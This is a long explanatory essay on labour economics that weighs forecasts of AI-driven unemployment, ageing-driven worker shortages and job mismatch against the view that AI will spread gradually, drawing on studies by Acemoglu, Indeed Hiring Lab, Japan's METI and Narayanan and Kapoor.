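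In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the gap with Germany would be half as large if the United States had aged as Germany did. The link between ageing and robot use held when they predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985. They did this to rule out the possibility that robots had caused some of the ageing, for instance by reducing the factory jobs that attract young immigrants.

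They found no similar effect on computers or manually operated machine tools, and they attribute the pattern to manufacturing, not services. The pattern is weak evidence that ageing will lead nursing homes to automate, or that it explains why law firms buy AI.

Ageing countries also export their machines. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that a country adopts because its workers are scarce never lower wages there. The same robots can lower wages and employment in a younger country that buys them after their price has fallen. A worker shortage in Germany could therefore contribute to the displacement of workers elsewhere.

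The newer study, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, examines incomes. Across 107 countries, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26 percent higher output per working-age adult in 2020. Across 722 local labor markets in the United States, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with about 16 percent higher wages by 2020, after adjustment for workers' age, sex, race and education. Neither total output in the countries nor total earnings in the US areas showed a clear change.

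Total output did not change, which is surprising because a lower birth rate shrinks the workforce. Fifty years after a drop of one birth per 100 people, the working-age population was about 15 percent smaller than it would have been. Because workers receive roughly 60 percent of income, a loss of that size should have cut output by nearly 10 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that machines and better methods made up the difference, and find faster productivity growth and more patents for labor-saving technology where birth rates were lower.

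They also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of a shortage of young workers from that of a smaller population, since military deaths were mostly of young men while civilian deaths included people of all ages. Across 31 countries, losing 1 percent of the population in military deaths was associated with income per person about 9 percent higher five decades later. The same loss in civilian deaths was associated with income about 4 percent lower, although that estimate is imprecise. With so few countries, this is suggestive evidence that employers respond to a lack of young workers in particular.

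Smith doubts the country-level result, with good reason. When Acemoglu and colleagues control for education, urbanization and world region together, the estimated effect shrinks from 23 percent to 4 percent (on the logarithmic scale they use), with a margin of error much larger than the effect itself. The estimate for total output is so imprecise that one fewer birth per 100 people could have raised or lowered output by about a quarter. The result for American wages holds up when controls are combined in the same way, but at about half its size. Smith suspects that it has another cause, since talented people and technology companies moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco for reasons unrelated to birth rates in 1940.

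The past may also be a poor guide to birth rates as low as today's. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who compares a rate of 1.56 children per woman, which leaves about 40 percent of the population after a century, with a rate of 0.75, which leaves about 3.5 percent. No country in the data has experienced anything like the second. MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a similar caution about China, whose working-age population may fall from 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100.

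If Acemoglu and colleagues are even partly right, Autor's 2024 statement needs a qualification. When workers become scarce, employers find ways to need fewer of them, so the economy will not necessarily run out.

### AI as a source of demand for workers

At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, Bezos said that people have "endless" things to do but that barriers now limit them, BNN Bloomberg reported in *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026). He expects AI to lower those barriers and lead to labour shortages, a forecast that doesn't depend on birth rates.

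Suppose a new factory costs $10 million to design and $5 million to build, and AI cuts the design cost to $1 million. The total falls from $15 million to $6 million, so every factory worth between those two amounts becomes worth building. Each one needs builders, electricians and people to run it. Designers may lose work, but demand rises for everyone who does what AI can't.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a more general version of the argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and that this spending creates new jobs. He expected AI to bring record growth in jobs and wages if governments let it spread.

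For either man to be right, the extra output and new kinds of work would have to create more jobs for people than AI takes over. That is possible if demand is elastic enough, but a shortage also requires the number of jobs to grow faster than the number of people who want them. And people must remain the scarce part of each project. If robots can build the factory as cheaply as AI can design it, there could be endless work to do but few jobs for people.

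Bezos has an interest in the optimistic view, since his startup Prometheus aims to use AI to speed up physical manufacturing. More importantly, he gave no date, number or occupation, so his forecast is even harder to check than Amodei's. An economist could still test it by checking whether pay rises fastest in the jobs that AI makes more useful, such as construction work in the example.

The demographic and AI arguments would reinforce each other if both were correct, because there would be fewer workers and more work. But ageing could also hide displacement. Even if each of Lightcast's 6 million missing workers left a vacancy that an unemployed person could fill, those vacancies would absorb only 6 million of the 10 million extra job-seekers implied by the low end of Amodei's range.

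### Would higher wages end the shortage?

Economists often object to the word "shortage" because wages can rise. If a hospital can't find nurses at $40 an hour, it can offer $45. Some retired nurses come back, some nurses in other jobs return to hospitals, and some hospitals decide they can manage with fewer. At a high enough wage, hospitals can find as many nurses as they want to hire, though labor may be expensive.

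A simple test of any claimed shortage is therefore whether pay for that work is rising faster than pay for other work. If vacancies stay high while relative pay is flat, the cause may be something other than a lack of people.

A shortage can last while wages adjust, though. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron used this delay to explain complaints about a shortage of engineers and scientists in the 1950s. In a simplified version of their model, employers want 100 more engineers every year at any given wage. Each 1 percent rise in pay reduces the number of unfilled jobs by 20, because it attracts some engineers and makes employers want fewer. Employers raise pay by 1 percent a year for every 50 jobs they can't fill.

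The gap then settles at 250 unfilled jobs. At that size, pay rises by 5 percent a year, which narrows the gap by 100 jobs a year, exactly as much as growing demand widens it. If employers reacted twice as fast, the gap would be 125. If demand stopped growing, the gap would disappear. The result is the same if demand is flat but 100 more workers retire each year than graduate into the field, so steady ageing can produce a lasting shortage in an ordinary market, though pay should rise throughout.

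In *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs* (2012), Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, argued that many employers who complained of a skills gap offered too little pay, had stopped training people and rejected applicants who hadn't already done the same job elsewhere. Lightcast forecasts a shortage but describes much the same habits. It says that while baby boomers were competing for work, employers learned to demand specific degrees, screen out as many applicants as possible and leave training to someone else. Some of the predicted shortage may therefore end when employers change how they hire.

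The United States had a labor shortage as recently as 2022. Lightcast counts 12 million job openings in March of that year, when wages were rising and low-paid workers were quitting for better offers. It blames the shortage of low-wage workers largely on the collapse of immigration during the pandemic, and says the pressure eased by 2023 as immigration recovered. Lightcast treats the episode as a preview of the larger shortage it expects before the end of the decade, though the episode also shows that immigration can relieve a shortage quickly.

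The wage argument is weakest for jobs that take years to learn, require a license or depend on public money. Gudell cites a projection from the Health Resources and Services Administration, a US government agency, that the country could be short of more than 140,000 full-time physicians by 2038. She doesn't say what pay it assumes. Higher pay would attract more students to medicine, but an American doctor trains for at least seven years after college. An office worker who loses a job to AI can't readily fill the vacancy either. Andreessen argued in another 2023 essay, *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, that regulation would also keep AI out of fields such as health care and education.

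But licensing rules can change. Ivanova recounts Autor's example of nurse practitioners, a job created in the 1960s, when the United States feared a shortage of physicians. With extra training, these nurses can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors could do before. Their numbers have grown by 40 percent in 20 years, and their median pay was $125,000 in 2022. Autor thinks AI could help more people without elite qualifications do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and teachers. If so, AI would relieve a shortage by increasing the number of people who can do the job.

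Public funding may also leave an employer unable to raise pay at all. If a government pays a nursing home a fixed amount per resident, the home can't outbid a warehouse for staff until the government pays more. Vacancies could then stay high for years without any rise in wages, and the wage test would miss a real shortage. For this kind of care, waiting lists and the number of residents per nurse are better evidence of a shortage than pay.

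## The case that unemployment and shortages will rise together

Some economists think the fit between workers and jobs will be a bigger problem than the total number of either. They expect AI to displace office workers while hospitals and building firms search for staff, and they think few of the displaced will be able to take those jobs. Gudell holds this view and also expects the workforce to shrink. She writes that people who fear AI will take all the jobs are "worrying about the wrong thing", because there will be work to do and the difficulty will be moving people into it quickly enough. The barriers she lists are licenses, retraining costs, distance and the pay people expect.

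If she is right, the usual remedies will work badly. Extra government spending would create jobs for unemployed office workers but also raise demand for nurses, who would already be in short supply. Admitting nurses from abroad would fill hospital jobs without employing any displaced accountants. Economists had similar arguments about mismatch between workers and jobs in the 1960s and after the 2008 financial crisis.

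### Fifty jobs lost and fifty gained

In a hypothetical economy with no unemployment or vacancies, 500 people work in offices and 500 in care. AI then removes 50 office jobs, and an ageing population adds 50 care jobs. If only 10 of the displaced office workers move into care, 40 people, or 4 percent of the workforce, are unemployed and 40 care jobs are vacant. Real economies always have some unemployment, so the 4 percent represents a rise of 4 percentage points.

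| Office workers who move into care | Unemployed | Unfilled care jobs | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Employers want 1,000 workers in every row, so unemployment varies only with how many people move. This remains true if total demand changes. If ageing added 80 care jobs and 10 people moved, the economy would be 30 workers short overall, with 70 vacancies, but unemployment would still be 4 percent. If ageing added only 20, the economy would be 30 jobs short, with 10 vacancies, and unemployment would again be 4 percent.

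Retraining takes time, so unemployment also depends on how fast jobs shift. Suppose that each year AI removes 10 office jobs, ageing adds 10 care jobs, and a quarter of the unemployed office workers finish training and move. Unemployment settles at 40 people, because a quarter of 40 is 10, the number who lose their jobs each year. If jobs shifted twice as fast, it would settle at 80. Once the shift ended, the 40 would fall to about 17 within three years. This kind of mismatch lasts only while jobs keep shifting, unless many of the displaced workers never move.

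Retirements and new graduates also help. If 20 office workers retire and 20 young people start their careers in care instead of offices, 20 of the 50 jobs change sector without anyone retraining. Higher pay in care should attract more movers and graduates, so the wage test for a shortage applies here too.

### The Indeed Hiring Lab projection

The most detailed American forecast of mismatch comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site where Gudell is chief economist. The economists Felix Aidala and Laura Ullrich published it on May 14, 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

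Aidala and Ullrich used a search-and-matching model, in which unemployed people and employers with vacancies look for each other and the number of hires depends on how many there are of each. Some unemployment exists even when there are enough jobs, because finding a match takes time. They divided the economy into ten sectors and added barriers between them, including retraining costs, credentials and differences in pay. The model also includes immigrants and new graduates, and students' choice of degree can respond to the job market. It excludes farm workers and the self-employed, leaving a labor force of 159.1 million in 2025.

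They held net immigration at its 2025 level of 410,000 people a year and wrote two scenarios for AI. In the replacing scenario, AI mostly eliminates tasks and jobs, and in the augmenting scenario, it mostly makes workers more productive and creates new tasks.

| Change from 2025 | By 2032, AI replaces workers | By 2040, AI replaces workers | By 2040, AI augments workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force | −5.9 million | −1.2 million | −1.2 million |
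| Employment | −8.8 million | −5.6 million | About −2 million |
| Resulting unemployment rate | About 7% | Near 8% | About 5% |

The 2032 unemployment rate follows from the other two figures in its column. The economy would lose 8.8 million jobs, but 5.9 million fewer people would be working or looking for work, so unemployment would rise by only about 2.9 million. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes 6.4 million of the lost jobs (72.7 percent) to ageing and reduced immigration, and the other 2.4 million to AI.

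That split depends on the scenario. By 2040 demography reduces employment by about 3.6 million jobs if AI replaces workers but only a little over 2 million if AI augments them, although the population is presumably the same in both. The two causes evidently interact in the model, so the 72.7 percent doesn't measure what ageing would do by itself.

Almost all the job losses from AI are in office industries. In the replacing scenario, the combined unemployment rate in information, finance, and professional and business services rises from 4 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2032. The rate in information, which includes software publishing and the media, reaches 21.2 percent, compared with 4.2 percent in construction, 4.0 percent in retail, and 4.9 percent in education and health.

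Aidala and Ullrich cite earlier Indeed research on nursing to show how hard it is to change fields. About 68 percent of people in nursing jobs came from another nursing job, and 72 percent of those who leave a nursing job take another one. Nearly a third of people in nursing jobs came from somewhere else, so the field is less closed than it may appear. But some of them may already have trained as nurses, so the figures don't show how many office workers could make the move.

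### How much depends on the assumptions

Indeed Hiring Lab projects unemployment of 4 to 5 percent in the sectors where it expects severe shortages, which is strange because the whole economy started at about 4.5 percent. If builders and hospitals were desperate for staff, people with the right skills should find work unusually fast, and their unemployment rate should be well below normal. An average can hide a shortage, since the education and health sector combines teachers with nurses. Vacancy figures would help settle the question, but the projection gives none and only describes the shortages.

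The projected fall in the labor force depends on when older people retire. Aidala and Ullrich assume a wave of retirements among people aged 65 to 75 between 2026 and 2032. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects nearly the opposite. Its September 2026 projections show the labor force growing by 5.5 million between 2025 and 2035, with 2.7 million more workers aged 65 and over. At an even pace, the labor force would grow by about 3.8 million by 2032, which differs from Indeed's figure by almost 10 million. Indeed leaves out farm workers and self-employed people, but that can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

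The latest data are closer to Indeed's projection than to the Congressional Budget Office's. Rainey reported that the US labor force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026, and Indeed's projection implies an average fall of about 840,000 a year. In January the Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected the labor force to grow in 2027 and 2028, though more slowly because of reduced immigration. The reported fall covers only one year, however, and weak hiring may have discouraged some people from looking for work.

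Bivens projects that the US-born labor force will shrink over the next decade, so growth in the total labor force depends on immigrants (*U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, Economic Policy Institute). If 500,000 more immigrants arrived each year than Indeed assumes, there would be 3.5 million more people by 2032. If two-thirds of them worked, they would offset about 40 percent of the projected fall in the labor force.

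The barriers between sectors are also an assumption. Aidala and Ullrich estimated the model's fixed values from 2024 and 2025 data. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Global Labor Market and Workforce Trends* (2026) reported that demand for labor had cooled and listed limited mobility among the pressures that were getting worse. A model fitted to years when few people were changing jobs may treat a temporary slowdown as a permanent barrier. Gudell herself thinks skills transfer further than most people realize. She gives the example of a project manager, a data analyst and a retail supervisor, who share a set of business skills that Indeed finds in more than 70 percent of jobs.

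The job site Indeed, a subsidiary of Recruit Holdings, makes its money by connecting employers with applicants. Aidala and Ullrich recommend better matching, along with cheaper retraining and more portable credentials. This commercial interest doesn't make the projection wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence on mobility from researchers who don't sell recruitment services.

### How far displaced workers can move

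In *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues mapped how Americans moved between 464 occupations from 2010 to 2017, then simulated a labor market on that map. Each round represents nearly seven weeks, and in each one every unemployed person sends one application. People are more likely to apply to occupations that others in their line of work have moved to, and to occupations with many vacancies. An employer with several applicants picks one at random, and a job with no applicants stays open.

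The researchers based their automation scenario on Frey and Osborne's estimates of the probability that computers could do each occupation. They treated the probability as the share of hours lost, so an occupation with a probability of 0.72 lost 72 percent of its hours. They then shortened everyone's working hours to keep the total number of jobs the same, which makes the scenario a much larger version of the office and care economy. Most of the change took about ten years.

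Unemployment rose from 5.3 percent to a peak of 6.7 percent, although there were as many jobs as before. When the researchers let anyone apply for any job, it rose only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent. The barriers more than doubled the increase, from 0.6 to 1.4 points. Long-term unemployment, which counts people out of work for more than about half a year, rose from 2.0 to 2.6 percent with the barriers and stayed almost flat without them. With the barriers, total unemployment eventually settled at 5.1 percent, slightly below where it began.

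Workers' prospects depended on surrounding occupations as well as their own. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides had the same probability of automation, 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 19 percent among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides, who could move more easily into growing occupations. Electricians and childcare workers had a low risk of automation, yet their long-term unemployment rose because people displaced from other fields competed for their jobs. Workers in a field with a supposed shortage could therefore face more competition than they do now.

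The result also depended on how unevenly automation affected occupations. When the simulation used estimates by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which most occupations were about equally suitable for machine learning, overall unemployment did not noticeably change. Mismatch arose when automation hit some occupations hard and spared others, especially when it hit neighboring occupations together and left workers no similar occupation to move into. If Amodei is right that AI will reach finance, consulting and law at the same time, the pattern of automation will look more like the Frey and Osborne scenario.

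The simulation has no wages, so care homes can't attract people by paying more, which probably makes the mismatch too large. It also makes the mismatch too small by assuming people will move anywhere in the country for a job. Both sets of automation estimates predate today's AI systems, and a map of job changes from 2010 to 2017 can't include occupations that have appeared since. The 1.4-point rise is best taken as evidence that mismatch alone can raise unemployment noticeably, but only weak evidence of how much AI will raise it.

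Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also used the model to simulate an ordinary recession and recovery. At the same vacancy rate, unemployment was higher during the recovery than during the recession, although the barriers between occupations never changed. An outward shift in the Beveridge curve, like the one Poleg measured, can therefore come from the business cycle as well as from mismatch.

### How many jobs will shift?

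Official estimates agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that private health care and social assistance will add more than 2.2 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, while office and administrative support will lose 752,100. That loss is 0.4 percent of the economy's 170.3 million jobs, so even if none of those office workers found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. However, the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and says its methods would be unlikely to work if progress became much faster.

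Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) expects a far larger shift in its revised estimate of employment in 2040, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (March 2026). It projects that the number of workers will fall from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million in 2040, but that AI, robots and better-trained workers will save the equivalent of about 2 million people, so it expects no large shortage overall. Within individual occupations, however, it projects large mismatches between the supply of workers and the demand for them.

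| Occupation in 2040 | Workers needed | Workers available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 10.4 million | 14.8 million | 4.4 million too many |
| Technical staff who put AI and robots to use | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 3.4 million too few |
| Other professional and technical | 10.9 million | 12.4 million | 1.6 million too many |
| Factory production | 7.3 million | 5.3 million | 2.1 million too few |
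| Other on-site work, such as construction and services | 25.5 million | 25.0 million | 0.5 million too few |

The surpluses and the shortages each total about 6 million people, so more than 9 percent of the workforce would be in the wrong kind of job. The office surplus is much as Gudell would expect, but the largest shortages are of engineers and factory workers, and the group that includes service jobs such as care is only 2 percent short.

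The same pattern appears in education and geography. METI expects 760,000 too many humanities and social science graduates and 1.24 million too few in science and engineering. Tokyo and its three neighboring prefectures have 1.9 million more workers than they need, most of them clerical, while the rest of the surrounding Kanto region is 890,000 short. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left out the barrier of distance, which would make Japan's mismatch harder to fix.

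The ministry's method makes a gap almost inevitable. To estimate demand, it assumes that investment grows by 4 percent a year to reach 200 trillion yen in 2040, works out how much labour the resulting industries would need, and subtracts the work that AI and robots could do. To estimate supply, it takes population forecasts and extends past trends in the occupations people enter. The figures therefore show what would happen if the economy changed but career choices followed past trends. Some students and employers would surely respond over 14 years, and the number of technical staff in the estimate rises from 2.4 million to 4.4 million on past trends alone.

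The result also depends on the growth plan. METI's June version, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), projects that the economy will grow by 1.7 percent a year after inflation if the investment happens, and by 0.1 percent without an active industrial policy. The shortage of 3.4 million technical staff comes from the higher-growth case. Without the investment, companies would probably need fewer engineers, and the clerical workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

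Faster progress in AI would increase the surplus of office workers. The ministry estimates that Japan would need 15.3 million clerical workers in 2040 without generative AI, 10.4 million in its main estimate and 6.8 million if AI advances more quickly. With the same supply of workers, the surplus in the fast case would be about 8 million. Demand for people to put AI and robots to use could also rise, which would worsen the shortage of those workers.

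The Recruit Works Institute, which belongs to the same corporate group as Indeed, forecasts no such balance for Japan. It expects the country to be short of 11 million workers by 2040, even with little economic growth. METI expects AI, robots and training to reduce the need for workers by 2 million, which is far too little to explain the difference between the two forecasts. Most of it must come from other assumptions about how much work there will be and how much each person can do.

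Even if the ministry is right about the surplus of clerical workers, they may not become unemployed. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* suggests that AI may eliminate fewer jobs in Japan than elsewhere, because employers there tend to keep staff for the long term and already struggle to find workers. Some companies might retrain clerks for technical jobs, and others might keep them on with too little to do. In the second case, factories would have vacancies they couldn't fill while the unemployment rate hardly changed, and the mismatch would be visible in low output per office worker.

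## The case that neither is coming soon

Another group of economists and computer scientists expects AI to change many jobs over the next ten years without causing mass unemployment or a general shortage of workers. They think the changes that forecasters on both sides expect within a few years will take decades. If AI spreads slowly, it can't displace a tenth of the workforce by 2030 or set off the burst of new projects that Bezos expects. The demographic shortage doesn't depend on AI, but productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a year would offset the fall in participation that Lightcast projects.

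The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but gradually.

### From a capable model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages. Researchers invent better methods, and companies turn them into products. People then learn to use the products, and organizations, professions and laws change to allow the full benefit. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Tawil describes the same position as three gaps, in capability, reliability and adoption.

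The capability gap has narrowed quickly, but the argument that neither mass unemployment nor a worker shortage is coming soon doesn't depend on that gap. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

Reliability matters because an average score doesn't show how a system fails. In an office where each report takes a person an hour, an AI system might get 70 percent of reports right. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of report, the office can hand those over and save 70 percent of the work. If it fails unpredictably, someone must check every report. With 20 minutes of checking and an hour to redo each failure, a report still takes 38 minutes of human time on average. With 45 minutes of checking, it takes 63 minutes, which is longer than writing it without AI.

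Narayanan's team tested the reliability of models that three leading AI companies had released over about 24 months, measuring whether they gave consistent results, coped with small changes, recognized their own mistakes and failed in ways people could undo. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that accuracy rose dramatically over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

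Adoption is the slowest stage in this account, and electricity is the main precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their plants around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

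The comparison has an obvious weakness, since an insurance company doesn't need a new building to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having instant access to AI isn't the same as using it. For almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. But a product update removed that barrier almost at once, and usage jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Reorganizing a hospital will be harder, and it isn't clear whether changing a typical office will be more like that or more like updating ChatGPT.

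Software engineering is the best early test, because AI is strong at it, programmers adopted AI quickly and few regulations restrict its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Narayanan estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job takes 70 percent as long, so output per engineer rises by 43 percent. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the industry formula given earlier implies that 16 percent of jobs would be lost, compared with 68 percent if output per engineer rose tenfold.

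That calculation holds only if people keep doing the other two-thirds of the work. Narayanan thinks those parts are growing as coding gets cheaper. Amodei would answer that AI companies can train the next model on whatever the current one does badly.

Narayanan stands by his claim "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He doubts that even this would put everyone out of work, because many limits lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. This example is convincing for new medicines but much less so for office work, which companies can reorganize without such long trials.

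### Large disruption, small net effect

The labor economist Guy Berger takes a similar view in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He is "reasonably confident" that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment. He also expects large gross disruption, with falling wages and costly moves for the people affected, even if the net effect on employment is small. He thinks most of the change will happen within jobs and that recessions will remain the main cause of swings in unemployment. He expects the process to take years and probably decades, although individual occupations may change quickly.

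The effect on unemployment depends heavily on how fast jobs disappear. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of US jobs, about 33 million, and everyone affected eventually finds other work. The extra unemployment at any moment would be the number of people displaced each month multiplied by the average number of months they spend looking for work.

| Time AI takes to eliminate the jobs | Jobs lost per month | Added unemployment if a new job takes 6 months to find | Added unemployment if it takes 2 years |
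|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 545,000 | 1.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 10 years | 273,000 | 1.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 years | 136,000 | 0.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 40 years | 68,000 | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |

Around the 2001 recession, unemployment rose by 1.8 points in a year. If 33 million jobs were lost over 20 years and people took six months to find new ones, the effect on unemployment would be hard to notice by comparison. If the same number were lost over five years and people took two years to find work, unemployment would rise to nearly 12 percent, which is within Amodei's range. Berger's view therefore depends on both a slow pace of job loss and enough new work for people to move into. Faster losses would also tend to lengthen the search, because more people would be competing for the same openings.

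Berger and Amodei could both be right. Berger defines persistent mass unemployment as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 that lasts longer. If unemployment reached 12 percent in 2029 and fell back to 5 percent by 2032, Amodei's forecast would have come true without contradicting Berger's.

He regards broad figures, such as employment by industry, as poor guides to AI's effects, so neither good nor bad totals would show whether he is right. He does advise readers not to trust high-confidence predictions about the labor market, including any of his own.

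### Bargaining power and policy

Some labor advocates think the argument about technology is a distraction. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer made this case in March 2024 in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. They blame slow wage growth on deliberate policy decisions that gave employers too much power over typical workers, and they list the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage among the causes. They think the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

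Suppose AI lets each person in a call center handle 15 calls an hour instead of 10. Staff with a strong union, or with other employers competing for them, can demand some of the gain as higher pay or shorter hours. Staff with neither may get nothing, and a third of them may lose their jobs if the number of calls stays the same. Bargaining power can also explain some complaints of a labor shortage, because an employer with enough power to hold pay down will often have vacancies that a higher wage would fill.

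Bivens and Zipperer's argument explains who gains from technology better than it explains how many people will have work. They were explaining wages in recent decades, when employers still needed people for most tasks. Bargaining power also depends on the job market, so if AI did cause high unemployment, workers would lose much of the power that the Economic Policy Institute wants to build up.

Technology companies also choose what to build. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI research leans too far toward replacing people because of both economic incentives and the culture of computer science. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, objects that a tool's effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy once it lowers prices, so nobody can tell from a product's design whether it will help workers.

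### Who gains from each alarm

A forecast of mass displacement also advertises AI companies' products, since it implies that they are good enough to replace a company's staff. AI companies can also profit from reassuring people about their jobs. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Tadepalli thinks AI companies talk this way because it sounds better than admitting that they plan to automate almost all work.

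Employers can use AI to explain layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI washing". In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI was "enabling a new way of working". Narayanan says that in every case they examined, the company was under financial pressure. That doesn't rule AI out, because a company short of money has more reason to use any tool that saves labor. But *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90 percent of executives said AI had had no impact on employment.

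Employers who warn of shortages often have something to gain. In March 2008 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that American companies were short of scientists and engineers. He asked Congress to let in more skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas, which are temporary and tied to an employer. More applicants would have let Microsoft hire more easily without raising pay, whether or not the shortage was real.

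The skeptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, and the Economic Policy Institute calls itself "the working peoples' think tank".

A forecaster's interest in a forecast doesn't make it false. If a company would blame AI for its layoffs whether or not AI had caused them, its announcement is almost worthless as evidence either way. The same is true of an employer who would complain of a shortage in any year. It makes sense to ignore such statements and look at things the speaker doesn't control, such as pay, vacancies and hiring at similar companies. People with an interest may also know more than anyone else. AI executives see models before the public does, and their recent forecasts of the speed of AI progress have been among the best.

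### AI progress beat most forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, his own included, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

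| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by the research group METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
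| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

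"Almost everyone" is slightly too strong for the first part of this period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster in one survey expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. The larger errors came in forecasts that ran into 2026.

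Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction now looks shaky. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had caught up with the best human forecasters on its test. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected, in *Not So Fast*, that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, which the comparison didn't allow for. The prediction hasn't failed yet, because the AI systems have only matched the best forecasters, but they would need to improve only slightly more to disprove it.

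### Why fast progress does not settle the question

One result of Todd's scoring favors the skeptics. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. Forecasters who badly misjudged AI were therefore still right about jobs. In a survey that Tawil cites, academic economists on average expect AI to improve significantly by 2030 without dramatically different economic results.

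Revenue is better evidence of adoption than test scores, because customers are paying. But even at only $60,000 each, the 163.6 million Americans with jobs would earn $9.8 trillion a year, and the two companies' worldwide revenue of $100 billion is about 1 percent of that. Revenue can also understate how much work AI has taken over. If AI costs a tenth as much as the person it replaces, $100 billion of AI could replace $1 trillion of pay.

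The share of work tasks done with AI's help is probably the most useful number in the table. It was also higher than forecast, which should concern the skeptics, but it was still only 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. If it doubled every five years, it would reach 23 percent by the end of 2035, a pace that would fit easily with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. If it doubled every two years, roughly the pace implied by Todd's forecast of 12 percent by 2027, it would reach 46 percent by the end of 2031.

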